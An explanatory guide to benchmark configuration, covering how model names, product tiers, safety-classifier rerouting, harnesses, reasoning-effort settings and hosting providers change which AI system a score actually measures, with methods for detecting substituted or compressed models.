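# How to tell which AI system was tested when reasoning effort, product tiers and harnesses vary

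## What a benchmark score is a score of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results, and a benchmark score is usually the share of those tasks that an AI system got right. People mostly quote the score beside a product name, as in "model X scored Y". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in one configuration and 99.9% in another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, did both runs itself, but changed the amount of reasoning it requested and the software that connected the model to the games.

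A configuration is everything a tester has to fix before a score refers to one system: the weights, the product that serves them, the reasoning effort, the harness, the budgets, the task set and the scoring rule. "GPT-6 Astra at low effort, in this harness, with one attempt per game" describes most of a configuration, which the name "GPT-6 Astra" alone does not. Running and scoring a single task involves nearly all the parts of a configuration. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a hypothetical example in which an AI system has to repair the code of a login page that lets people in when the password field is empty.

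### From the request to the weights

The tester's program sends the task to the developer's servers as a request. A request to OpenAI's interface for programmers (its API) contains the text of the task, a model name and settings such as the reasoning effort and the tools that the model may use. Any setting that the tester leaves out takes a default value. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, runs at medium effort unless the request specifies another level. Testers cannot control every setting. For example, the GPT-6 models do not accept a temperature, the usual control on how random the output is, while reasoning is switched on.

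The model name in the request may be a snapshot, which is a dated name meant to stay fixed, or an alias, which the provider can point at new weights. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised that models with the same snapshot date, such as 20240620, are identical on every platform, while its aliases move to the newest snapshot automatically. ChatGPT's menu entry "Latest" works like an alias. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, it now leads to GPT-6.2 at most settings for users who have the new menu. Some names are harder to classify, such as `gpt-6-astra`, which has no date but is the only snapshot listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

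A product tier is a label under which a company sells access, such as "pro" or the name of a model in a family. It may indicate different weights, more computation or different safeguards. For example, ChatGPT's GPT-6 menu covers two models. The settings from Instant to Extra High change how long GPT-6 Sol thinks, and the last setting, Pro, uses GPT-6 Astra instead.

Next there may be a router, a program that picks a model for each message. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety-test report released with GPT-5, describes one that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model according to the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and phrases such as "think hard about this". OpenAI has since cut back on this routing. On the Plus and Pro plans, the Instant setting does not automatically move up to a higher thinking level, though OpenAI keeps the right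 to switch models for safety. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* describes a similar change for most large organisations. Usage limits still cause switches. A subscriber to the $200 Pro plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro then gets GPT-5.6 at medium thinking. Somebody who typed a long benchmark into ChatGPT by hand could therefore collect answers from two models and record them all under one name.

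Safeguards can also send a task to a different model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. If they flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the answer. Anthropic tells the user when this happens and said it affected under 5% of sessions. That is an average over all users, and a computer security benchmark is very different from the average session. The login task concerns a security hole, so it might well trigger the classifiers. The response would then depend on how the tester accessed the model. With the current version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications fall back to an Opus model automatically, but API customers have to set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic also sells approved organisations Claude Mythos 5,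 which has the same weights as Fable 5 but with some of the safeguards lifted.

A model's weights, the numbers it has learned by a given point in training, are also called a checkpoint. Two checkpoints can share one name, the reverse of the Fable and Mythos case. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, received and tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If a developer publishes a model's weights, several companies may serve the model, and they may differ in how much text they let it take in or how coarsely they round its weights.

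Training compute is the arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to produce a model's weights before release, while inference compute is used each time the model answers. If "GPT-6 Astra" referred to the same weights in both ARC-AGI-3 runs, the scores of 17.5% and 99.9% came from the same training compute, and only the inference compute could differ. The distinction matters legally because some rules set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has duties, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

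### From the weights to the score

Before it answers, the model reasons in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning from customers but charges for it as output. In a sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. The reasoning effort setting influences how much the model reasons before it answers or acts. At `low`, it might look at the login code and patch the first fault it finds, while at `high` it might also check the rest of the file. The setting guides the amount of reasoning but doesn't fix it, since at any given level the models use fewer tokens on easy tasks and more on hard ones. A tester can also cap the output. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the response contains no visible answer, and a marking program that doesn't check for this will count it as wrong.

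Repairing the login takes more than one reply. The model only produces text, so another program has to open files and run commands. That program, called the harness or scaffold, supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory and carries out its actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is one example. The model writes a command to open the file that checks passwords, and the harness runs the command and sends back the contents. The model then writes a correction, and the harness applies it, runs the site's tests and returns the error messages. This continues until the model signals that the job is done or a limit stops it. Anthropic therefore says that evaluating "an agent", meaning a model that acts in steps like these, involves evaluating the model and the harness working together. An "evaluation harness" is different software, which hands out the tasks, records the runs and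 adds up the marks. Here "harness" on its own always means the software that the model works through.

Each turn of the loop is a new request, so the model's private reasoning from earlier turns may not carry over. Keeping it available in later turns is called retained reasoning. If a model works out at turn three why an empty password gets through, retained reasoning lets it build on that at turn four. Otherwise it has only the visible record and may have to work out the reason again. OpenAI advises developers to pass the reasoning back whenever the model is using tools.

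Long jobs run into another limit, the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once (1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra). Compaction replaces old conversation history with a summary as the window fills. McFadyen and colleagues set compaction to start at 130,000 tokens, well before the smallest window among their models was full. A summary may omit a detail that matters later, such as the name of a second file with the same fault.

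The token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. With a budget of a million tokens, the attempt to repair the login ends at a million whether or not the repair is finished. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens together. Other testers limit only the output, the number of turns or the elapsed time, so two budgets with the same number can set quite different limits.

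One attempt is also a weak basis for a score, because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time. The sampling budget is the number of answers or attempts allowed per task, together with the rule that turns them into one score, such as "five attempts, any success counts". Two common rules are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and consensus@k, the score when the most common of k answers is submitted. Suppose a model answers a mathematics question five times, with 12, 12, 15, 12 and 9, and the right answer is 15. The model succeeds if any correct answer counts, but fails under consensus because the submitted answer is 12. Consensus suits questions with short answers, but it is of little use for the login task, where five repairs would hardly ever match word for word.

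The last component is the grader, which marks the result. In Anthropic's hypothetical login example, tests try an empty password and a missing one, a second AI model judges the quality of the code against written criteria, and a few other automatic checks run. A secure but clumsily written fix can pass if a weighted total is enough and fail if every grader has to approve. The task set is part of the configuration for a similar reason. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, points out that testers who use the same benchmark name may run different versions or implement it differently.

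### Three questions and their configurations

Readers tend to use the same score to answer three different questions: how good the weights are, usually compared with another model's; how good the product is as the company sells it; and what a well-funded user could get out of it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government institutes in ten jurisdictions, advises testers to settle the purpose before they choose a benchmark, because the purpose determines the settings.

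To compare the weights of different models, a tester needs to use the same harness, prompts and budgets for each, with no router or safeguard that substitutes another model without notice. But weights can't be tested without some prompt and harness, and even a neutral one may suit one model better than another. NAAIMES requires identical marking for every model but is less strict about prompts and settings, because a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about what the model can do. A tester can therefore learn only how the weights compare under the shared conditions, which is still worth knowing.

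The same interventions would invalidate a test of the product as sold, because the router, the safeguards and the default effort are part of what the customer pays for. When the safeguards hand a task to an older model, the customer gets that model's answer. The tester also has to say which customers the result applies to, because free users of ChatGPT currently get GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, and never reach GPT-6 in ordinary chat.

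Measuring the most a well-funded user could get from a model requires elicitation, the work of getting the model to show the most it can do in a test. (NAAIMES uses the word a little more broadly, for bringing out whatever level of ability the test is about.) A tester might rewrite the instructions for the login task after seeing the model misread them, give it better tools and then raise the budget. NAAIMES warns against making these changes on the same tasks that produce the final score, because the improvement may then hold only for those tasks. Dangerous-capability evaluations mostly need to measure the most a model can do. They test whether a system could give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or could act dangerously by itself. One example is a test of whether a model can break into a simulated company network. A high score on such a test shows that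 the model has the ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a richer or more patient user might have got further.

| Part of the configuration | How good are the weights? | How good is the product as sold? | What could a well-funded user get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the request | A fixed snapshot | Whatever the customer selects, with any alias or router | The strongest version within that user's reach |
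| Safeguards | Off, or on with a record of every diverted task | On | Off, if the user could obtain approved access or find a way round them |
| Reasoning effort | A stated level, as comparable as possible across models | The default | Whichever level does best in trials |
| Harness | The same for every model | The one the company ships | The best one available for the task |
| Token budget | Equal for every model | The product's own limits | Large enough that more brings no further gain |
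| Attempts | Equal, with an average over several | One per task, repeated only to steady the estimate | Many, where the user could recognise a success |

The last cell applies only when the answers can be checked. Fifty attempts at the login are useful because the tests show which repair works. Without a way to check the answers, the user can't tell which of the fifty to choose.

Published tables often mix the three. ARC Prize uses its two harnesses to answer two separate questions and now labels both on its leaderboard. Anthropic's benchmark table for Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to the highest available effort with safeguards on, which is what a customer who pays for the top setting gets. But three scores in the Fable 5.2 column, two for cybersecurity tests and one for protein design, come from Mythos 5.2, which only approved organisations can use. Anthropic marks these with small labels beside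 the figures, and anyone who copies the column without the labels will credit Fable with scores that a Fable customer cannot get.

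## Establishing which weights and which product answered

A tester who uses a developer's own API can usually find out which model answered. It takes several checks, though, and most of them are only possible while the test is running:

1. Find the dated snapshot and put it in the request. If the provider offers only an alias, write down where the alias pointed that day.
2. Save the model name that comes back with every response, and compare it with the name in the request.
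3. Note which company served the model, through which interface (an API, an app, or a programming tool with its version number), and on what dates.
4. Ask whether a router or a safeguard could have passed any task to another model, and count the tasks where one did.
5. Keep a fixed sample of prompts and answers, and repeat the prompts later to see whether the service has changed.

### The name sent and the name returned

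Two testers could use the same alias on the same day and test different weights. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the model behind an alias can change and depends on the customer's approved access, at least for customers in its programme for security work. A dated snapshot avoids this problem, but some models, including GPT-6 Astra, don't have one. For those models, the date of the run is the best clue to the version.

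The model name in a response can be more exact than the one the tester requested. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a user posted a log from a session set to GPT-5.3-Codex. The model field in the response read `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`, which is a dated name for a different model. A mismatch like this is good evidence of a switch, but a match is weaker evidence that the requested model answered, because the provider fills in the field and a reseller passing off a cheap model as an expensive one can enter any name.

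Asking the model what it is doesn't work well either. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put identity questions to several open-weight models, 500 times each. The models gave their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, but direct questions about size or compression succeeded less than 5% of the time. When the researchers added a sentence to the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's text) telling three of the models that they were Meta's LLaMA, those models usually identified themselves as LLaMA.

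### What a tier label can mean

Readers can't tell from an exact name alone how a product differs from related ones. OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna are separate models in a family, each with its own weights, so a Sol score does not apply to Luna. The version number also matters, because GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol are different releases.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the opposite case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the current versions are still "the same underlying model" under different safeguards, so the two should score the same on a benchmark that never triggers the safeguards. Anthropic described the performance of the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as effectively the same in sessions where no request went to the older model.

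Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but perform very differently on hacking tasks. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity evaluations on Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of handing them to Opus 4.8, and Fable made no progress. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world, so Fable's result shows the effect of its classifiers. Anthropic also planned a version of Fable 5 for life scientists with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on, so the name "Fable 5" alone doesn't identify which safeguards were running.

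A product for approved security researchers can also have its own weights. OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026 for vetted security firms and researchers. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide for users of OpenAI's programming tool, describes it as a fine-tuned variant, which means that OpenAI changed GPT-5.4's weights through further training so that it would refuse less security work. Although GPT-5.4-Cyber looks like a counterpart to Mythos from the outside, a tester can't carry a score over to it from GPT-5.4 as one can, with care, from Mythos to Fable.

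OpenAI has used "Pro" to mean several things. It used to be part of a separate model name, as in o3-pro. Since GPT-5.6 it has been a mode that the user sets independently of reasoning effort, so a full description needs both settings ("pro mode, medium effort"). In ChatGPT, Pro is both the menu setting that leads to Astra and the name of a subscription. "We tested the Pro version" could mean any of these, and readers can tell which only if they are given both the model name and the mode.

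### Safeguards that change the model: GPT-5.3-Codex

Model switches that a provider makes for safety are harder to allow for in a test than those caused by usage limits, because safety switches depend on what the tasks are about. The GPT-5.3-Codex episode in February 2026 is an example.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February. This was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its own risk framework. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), dated 5 February, announced classifiers that would look for signs of suspicious activity and said that developers doing security work "may be impacted". It did not mention that another model might answer.

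On the afternoon of 12 February, the Hacker News user noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex, which they had been using since the morning, had become much slower and felt different. The user switched on detailed logs and found GPT-5.2 in the model field. The user said the problem came back on a later day, even after verification through OpenAI's access programme. A post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, appears to quote the company as saying that it planned to add notices to all versions of Codex, its programming tool, telling users that "they are being rerouted due to these checks", and that users could verify their identity to regain access. If the quotation is genuine, some users were getting GPT-5.2 before Codex had a notice to inform them.

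The notice existed by the end of April. Vaughan's summary of OpenAI's documentation describes two levels of rerouting. When a classifier found signs of suspicious activity, it sent the whole request to GPT-5.2, whether the user had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute everything from that account until the user got approved access or the restriction expired. Ordinary work also set off the classifier, including code for logins and cookies, programs that read network traffic, and tests of a program's security. One user reported being flagged while tidying up a user interface.

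Vaughan suggests sending a trivial request and reading the model field in the reply. That would reveal a restriction on the whole account but miss the rerouting of single requests, because a trivial request contains nothing for the classifier to flag. To detect rerouting, a tester has to read the field on every response. On a benchmark of mixed programming tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex would probably answer most tasks and GPT-5.2 would answer the ones that resemble hacking. Since GPT-5.2 is weaker at programming, the combined score would probably be too low for GPT-5.3-Codex, with most of the shortfall in the security tasks.

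OpenAI's more recent safeguards are easier to spot. A flagged API request can now return a `cyber_policy` error, sometimes partway through an answer, and repeated flags can suspend access to the model. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an OpenAI help page, describes an extra automated check in ChatGPT, Codex and the API that can delay or withhold a response. An earlier version of the page, from June 2026, gave users the option to retry with a faster and possibly less capable model, so this switch happens only if the user chooses it. OpenAI still applies different safeguards in Codex and the API, so a result from one may not hold in the other.

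On Anthropic's API, by contrast, a flagged request returns a normal response instead of an error, with the stop reason "refusal" and a category for the policy area, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A marking program that looks only for a right answer will count this as a failure by the model. Inspect, the testing software of the UK AISI (the AI Security Institute), lets a tester name up to three fallback models to try in order when a classifier declines a request. Its documentation gives the example of Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Counting refusals as failures gives a score for Fable, while using a fallback gives a score for a pair of models. Both methods are legitimate, but a reader needs the number of refusals to interpret either score.

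### The same weights in a changed product: Claude Code

In March and April 2026 many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that Claude had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three product changes and said that the API and the systems that run the model were unaffected. Users could reasonably have guessed instead that Anthropic had swapped or compressed the model.

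| Change | In force (2026) | Models | Effect that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly lower intelligence in internal tests, with much shorter waits |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool; no score given |
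| Instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus models |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The company told users about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most stayed on the default. Users who had set the effort by hand would not have noticed the change.

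The bug came from an attempt to save money and time. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request (retained reasoning), and Anthropic stores recent conversations so that it can process them again cheaply. After an hour without activity the stored copy would be gone anyway, so the engineers decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, the program deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the program deleted even the reasoning from the current task. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Each deletion also made the stored copy unusable, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits so quickly.

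The brevity instruction set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no harm. It found the 3% drop only later, when it ran broader evaluations and removed lines of the system prompt one at a time.

Claude Code's behaviour changed on six dates in under seven weeks, while "Opus 4.6" remained the correct name of the model throughout. Two of the problems overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. The third began on 16 April, the day Opus 4.7 came out, so a user who switched models that day and compared the results with the previous week's was comparing new weights under a new instruction with old weights without it.

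A benchmark could have missed all three changes. Tests through the API bypassed them. A test inside Claude Code would have avoided the first two if it specified its effort level and began a fresh session for each task, since the bug appeared only after an hour's pause. Anthropic's own staff had trouble reproducing the bug, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it, and took more than a week to find the cause. We have only Anthropic's word that the weights stayed the same, but its account fits the fact that reversing a setting, fixing a bug and deleting an instruction were enough to resolve the problems. Version 2.1.101 of Claude Code fixed the bug, and all three problems were gone by version 2.1.116, so testers should record the tool's version as carefully as the model's name.

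### The same weights at different hosts

The name of an open-weight model does not identify the company running it. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It ran the questions from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 32 times at each host with reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports the results. Six commercial hosts had a median score of 93.3%. Amazon's was 83.3%, Microsoft Azure's 80.0% and CompactifAI's 36.7%.

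CompactifAI sells compressed models, which probably explains most of its deficit, although it advertises that compression retains the original accuracy. Azure's deficit came from its serving software, not its weights. A Microsoft employee said Azure was running an old version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, that ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium. With a newer version, Azure's score rose to 93.3% within days. The whole 13-point gap therefore came from a difference in effort, even though every host's result was labeled "high". Groq's score also rose to 93.3% after a fix, while Amazon's fell to 80.0%.

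Epoch AI later found something similar when it ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and changed only the host. Every model's score varied between hosts. One cause was that Amazon's service did not receive the correct effort setting for gpt-oss from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts. As a result, the model performed the same on Amazon at low, medium and high effort. This might also explain Amazon's score in the Artificial Analysis test, but if the fault lay in the handover from OpenRouter, it would not affect anyone who tested Amazon's service directly.

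Most of the other causes Epoch AI lists are mundane. Some hosts rejected requests because they were too busy. Some returned empty or truncated answers, and some allowed less output than they advertised. gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens on some of these questions, so a low output limit alone was enough to rule out a host. Newer models fared worse than established ones, which is a problem because people most want scores in the first days after a release.

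Epoch AI's comparison makes hosts look worse than careful testing would, because it counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI normally resolves all errors before reporting a score. Small gaps may also be due to chance. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and it could not distinguish that spread from noise on so few questions. Differences of two or three points between hosts on GPQA-Diamond therefore mean little, but a drop from 93.3% to 80.0% over 32 runs needs an explanation.

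The kind of API can matter as much as the host. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own API and the standard format that most hosts share on tau-bench, a test of customer service tasks. The developer's own API is therefore a sensible reference point. A tester who can't reproduce the published score there should hesitate to blame another host.

### Testing for a substituted or compressed model

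A host can save money by quantizing a model (storing each weight with fewer bits) or by serving a smaller model under the larger one's name. A benchmark is a poor way to catch either practice. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) points out that an overall score doesn't identify the model that answered or measure how much of the traffic went to other models. Statistical tests compare the text of the responses instead of relying on a score.

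The best known comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, many times each, and asks whether the two piles of answers could have come from the same source. In the main version, the auditor lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the two piles, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is then:

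average agreement within the reference answers + average agreement within the service's answers − 2 × average agreement between the two

Suppose two reference answers agree at 10% of positions on average, two answers from the service at 12%, and a reference answer and a service answer at 10%. The distance is 0.10 + 0.12 − 0.20 = 0.02. If the two sources were identical, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To test whether 0.02 could be luck, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random piles, recalculate the distance, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

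The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from full 32-bit ones. It always detected when one model had been replaced by another, except within Meta's Llama family, where it detected a swap between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. That exception matters because a smaller model from the same family is an obvious choice for a host that wants to cut costs.

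Gao and colleagues then tested 31 Llama services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. They counted both 16-bit and 32-bit weights as acceptable. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed, and says that Together did not see the results before publication.

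A service that fails the test is not necessarily worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two services correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.39). The test also doesn't identify the cause of a failure. It requires the same settings on both sides, and *CertClaim* (2026) observes that an honest provider that changes its deployment will look like one that has substituted the model. Claude Code's instruction to be brief would very likely have caused it to fail such a test, even though the weights had not changed.

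When Cai and colleagues later repeated the test on quantized versions of smaller models, they found lower power, always below 20% and usually close to the test's false alarm rate of 5%. They also trained text classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantized version, but these did no better than chance. Other researchers had earlier used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in a family about 80% of the time. An auditor who has only the text is therefore likely to notice a different model but unlikely to notice a mildly compressed one.

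A dishonest host can make detection harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model, or by recognising well-known benchmark questions and answering those with the real one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this mixing of models with a test that ranks the service's answers against the reference model's. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. The paper reports higher statistical power than earlier methods when only part of the traffic comes from a 4-bit copy of the model, but the method is for open-weight models, where the auditor can run a reference copy.

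Nobody outside the company has the weights of a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude, so the reference has to be the official API or an earlier sample from the same service. Gao and colleagues' method allows an earlier sample as the reference, and providing one is the best use of the fixed sample in the fifth check. A tester could keep ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the day of the benchmark and collect the same number a month later. A clear difference would show that something had changed, though not whether it was the weights, the system prompt or the effort. The published power figures come from models that answered without reasoning first, so they are probably only a rough guide for current models.

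Fingerprinting identifies which known model a service most resembles. Some methods need very little text. When asked for a "random" number, for example, a model picks some numbers more often than others, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the distribution of their single-token answers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fingerprinted what they call shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to customers in countries where the official APIs are unavailable. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. They tested 24 model endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed the fingerprint check. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers.

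Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching another model is evidence of a swap but not proof, and that a service that passes today could change its model tomorrow. But whatever the reason for it, a score of 37% on MedQA is not a fair result for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An unofficial reseller's address in a paper's code is reason to treat the model names in that paper as unconfirmed.

Stronger evidence requires help from the provider. Some APIs return log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token, and Cai and colleagues consider these a firmer basis for a test than text. But in March 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens and Anthropic's returned none. Providers can also choose to install a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that can certify which program and weights it is running.

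Even then, the parties have to agree on what counts as the same model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) defines a model's identity as its family and size, and treats numerical precision as a variant. Under that definition, a host could cut the weights from 16 bits to 4 and still serve the model it advertised.

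## Setting and reporting reasoning effort

Once a tester knows which weights were tested, the next setting to identify is reasoning effort, which can change a score as much as a new model does. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), Sun, Kwon and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, solved 76% of them at medium effort and 85% at high.

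### How a model learns to follow the setting

An effort level usually reaches the model as text. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models receive a line such as "Reasoning effort: low" in the system prompt. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, presumes that GPT-5.6 works similarly, though OpenAI has not published its method. The line has little effect unless the model has learned to respond to it. Developers teach it to do so in two main ways, which they can combine. They can train the model on examples that pair each label with answers containing the right amount of reasoning. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a numerical reward strengthens whatever worked. They then subtract from the reward for every token of reasoning, and subtract more when the label is for low effort.

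*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives the formula for this deduction. Effort is a number b from 1 to 100, and the deduction, up to a fixed maximum, is:

k(b) × reasoning tokens ÷ a reference length, where k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min)/τ)

Here b_min is the lowest effort level used in training, and k₀ is the penalty rate at that level. The constant τ controls how fast the rate falls as effort rises, with each increase of τ reducing it to about 37% of its previous value. Suppose that τ is 25, a correct answer earns 1 point, and the model loses 0.05 points per thousand tokens at effort 50. The penalty is then 0.018 points at effort 75 and 0.007 at effort 100. Using another thousand tokens improves the model's expected score only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points at effort 50, or 0.7 at effort 100.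 DeepSeek's public API calls effort levels 50, 75 and 100 low, high and max, so its "low" is halfway up the scale.

The same arithmetic suggests why a model might not reason at all. If reasoning adds nothing on an easy prompt, any penalty on reasoning tokens makes zero tokens the best choice, whatever the effort level. According to *Reasoning*, part of UK AISI's documentation for Inspect, GPT-5.6 models treat the effort setting as a maximum rather than a minimum, and may produce no reasoning tokens on easy prompts even at the higher levels. OpenAI may have trained them with such a penalty, but that is a guess.

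Other developers train effort levels differently. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, gave each training problem a token budget and scored any answer that exceeded it at −1, even if the answer was correct. It trained nine specialist models this way, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of task, and then combined them into one model. Nothing in these procedures ensures that "high" means the same amount of reasoning at different companies.

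### Effort levels and token limits

An effort level influences when a model ends its response, while a token limit cuts the response off. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the effort setting also affects the visible text and the number of tool calls, so it matters even when the model's private reasoning is off. Anthropic's API sets the hard limit with a separate parameter, `max_tokens`. Some open-weight models have a limit that still allows an answer. With Qwen3, the software interrupts the reasoning at a chosen length, inserts an instruction to stop thinking, and lets the model answer from its reasoning so far.

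Reasoning effort and token caps can work against each other. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) had two gpt-oss models answer multiple-choice questions at low or medium effort and recorded the length of the reasoning. They then cut off a high-effort run on the same question at that length and took the answer the model favoured. The completed lower-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than the truncated high-effort runs. High effort could still reach a higher final accuracy when allowed to finish. When both were stopped at 512 tokens, most of the lower-effort advantage came from runs that had already finished. A tester who combines high effort with a tight cap may therefore get a worse score than at low effort, and needs to report both settings.

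A spending limit has a similar effect. In Sun and colleagues' test of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software, a run that cost more than $5 counted as a failure even if the repair worked. High-effort runs cost more, so they are the most likely to fail under this rule.

Some software also converts an effort level into a token budget. For Claude models up to version 4.5, Inspect turns "high" into a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens. For models that need a budget, OpenRouter sets "high" to 80% of the request's output limit, which is 16,000 tokens for a limit of 20,000 and 80,000 for a limit of 100,000. A tester who raises that limit only to avoid truncated answers therefore also raises the reasoning effort.

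### What the labels mean at each provider

Inspect accepts seven labels (none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max) and translates them into whatever each provider supports. UK AISI's documentation of these translations shows how little the labels have in common:

| Model | If the tester sets nothing | If the tester asks for "none" | If the tester asks for "max" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium | Reasoning off | max |
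| GPT-6 Astra | medium | Error | max |
| Claude Opus 5 | high | Reasoning off | max |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | Still reasons | max |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | Still reasons | high |
| Grok 4.5 | high | Still reasons | high |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | Reasoning off | max |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Reasoning off | Reasoning off | high |

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 default to max reasoning effort. In the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20, the effort setting controls how many agents work together. Because that is a different kind of system, a table that lists its "high effort" score alongside other models' scores should note the difference.

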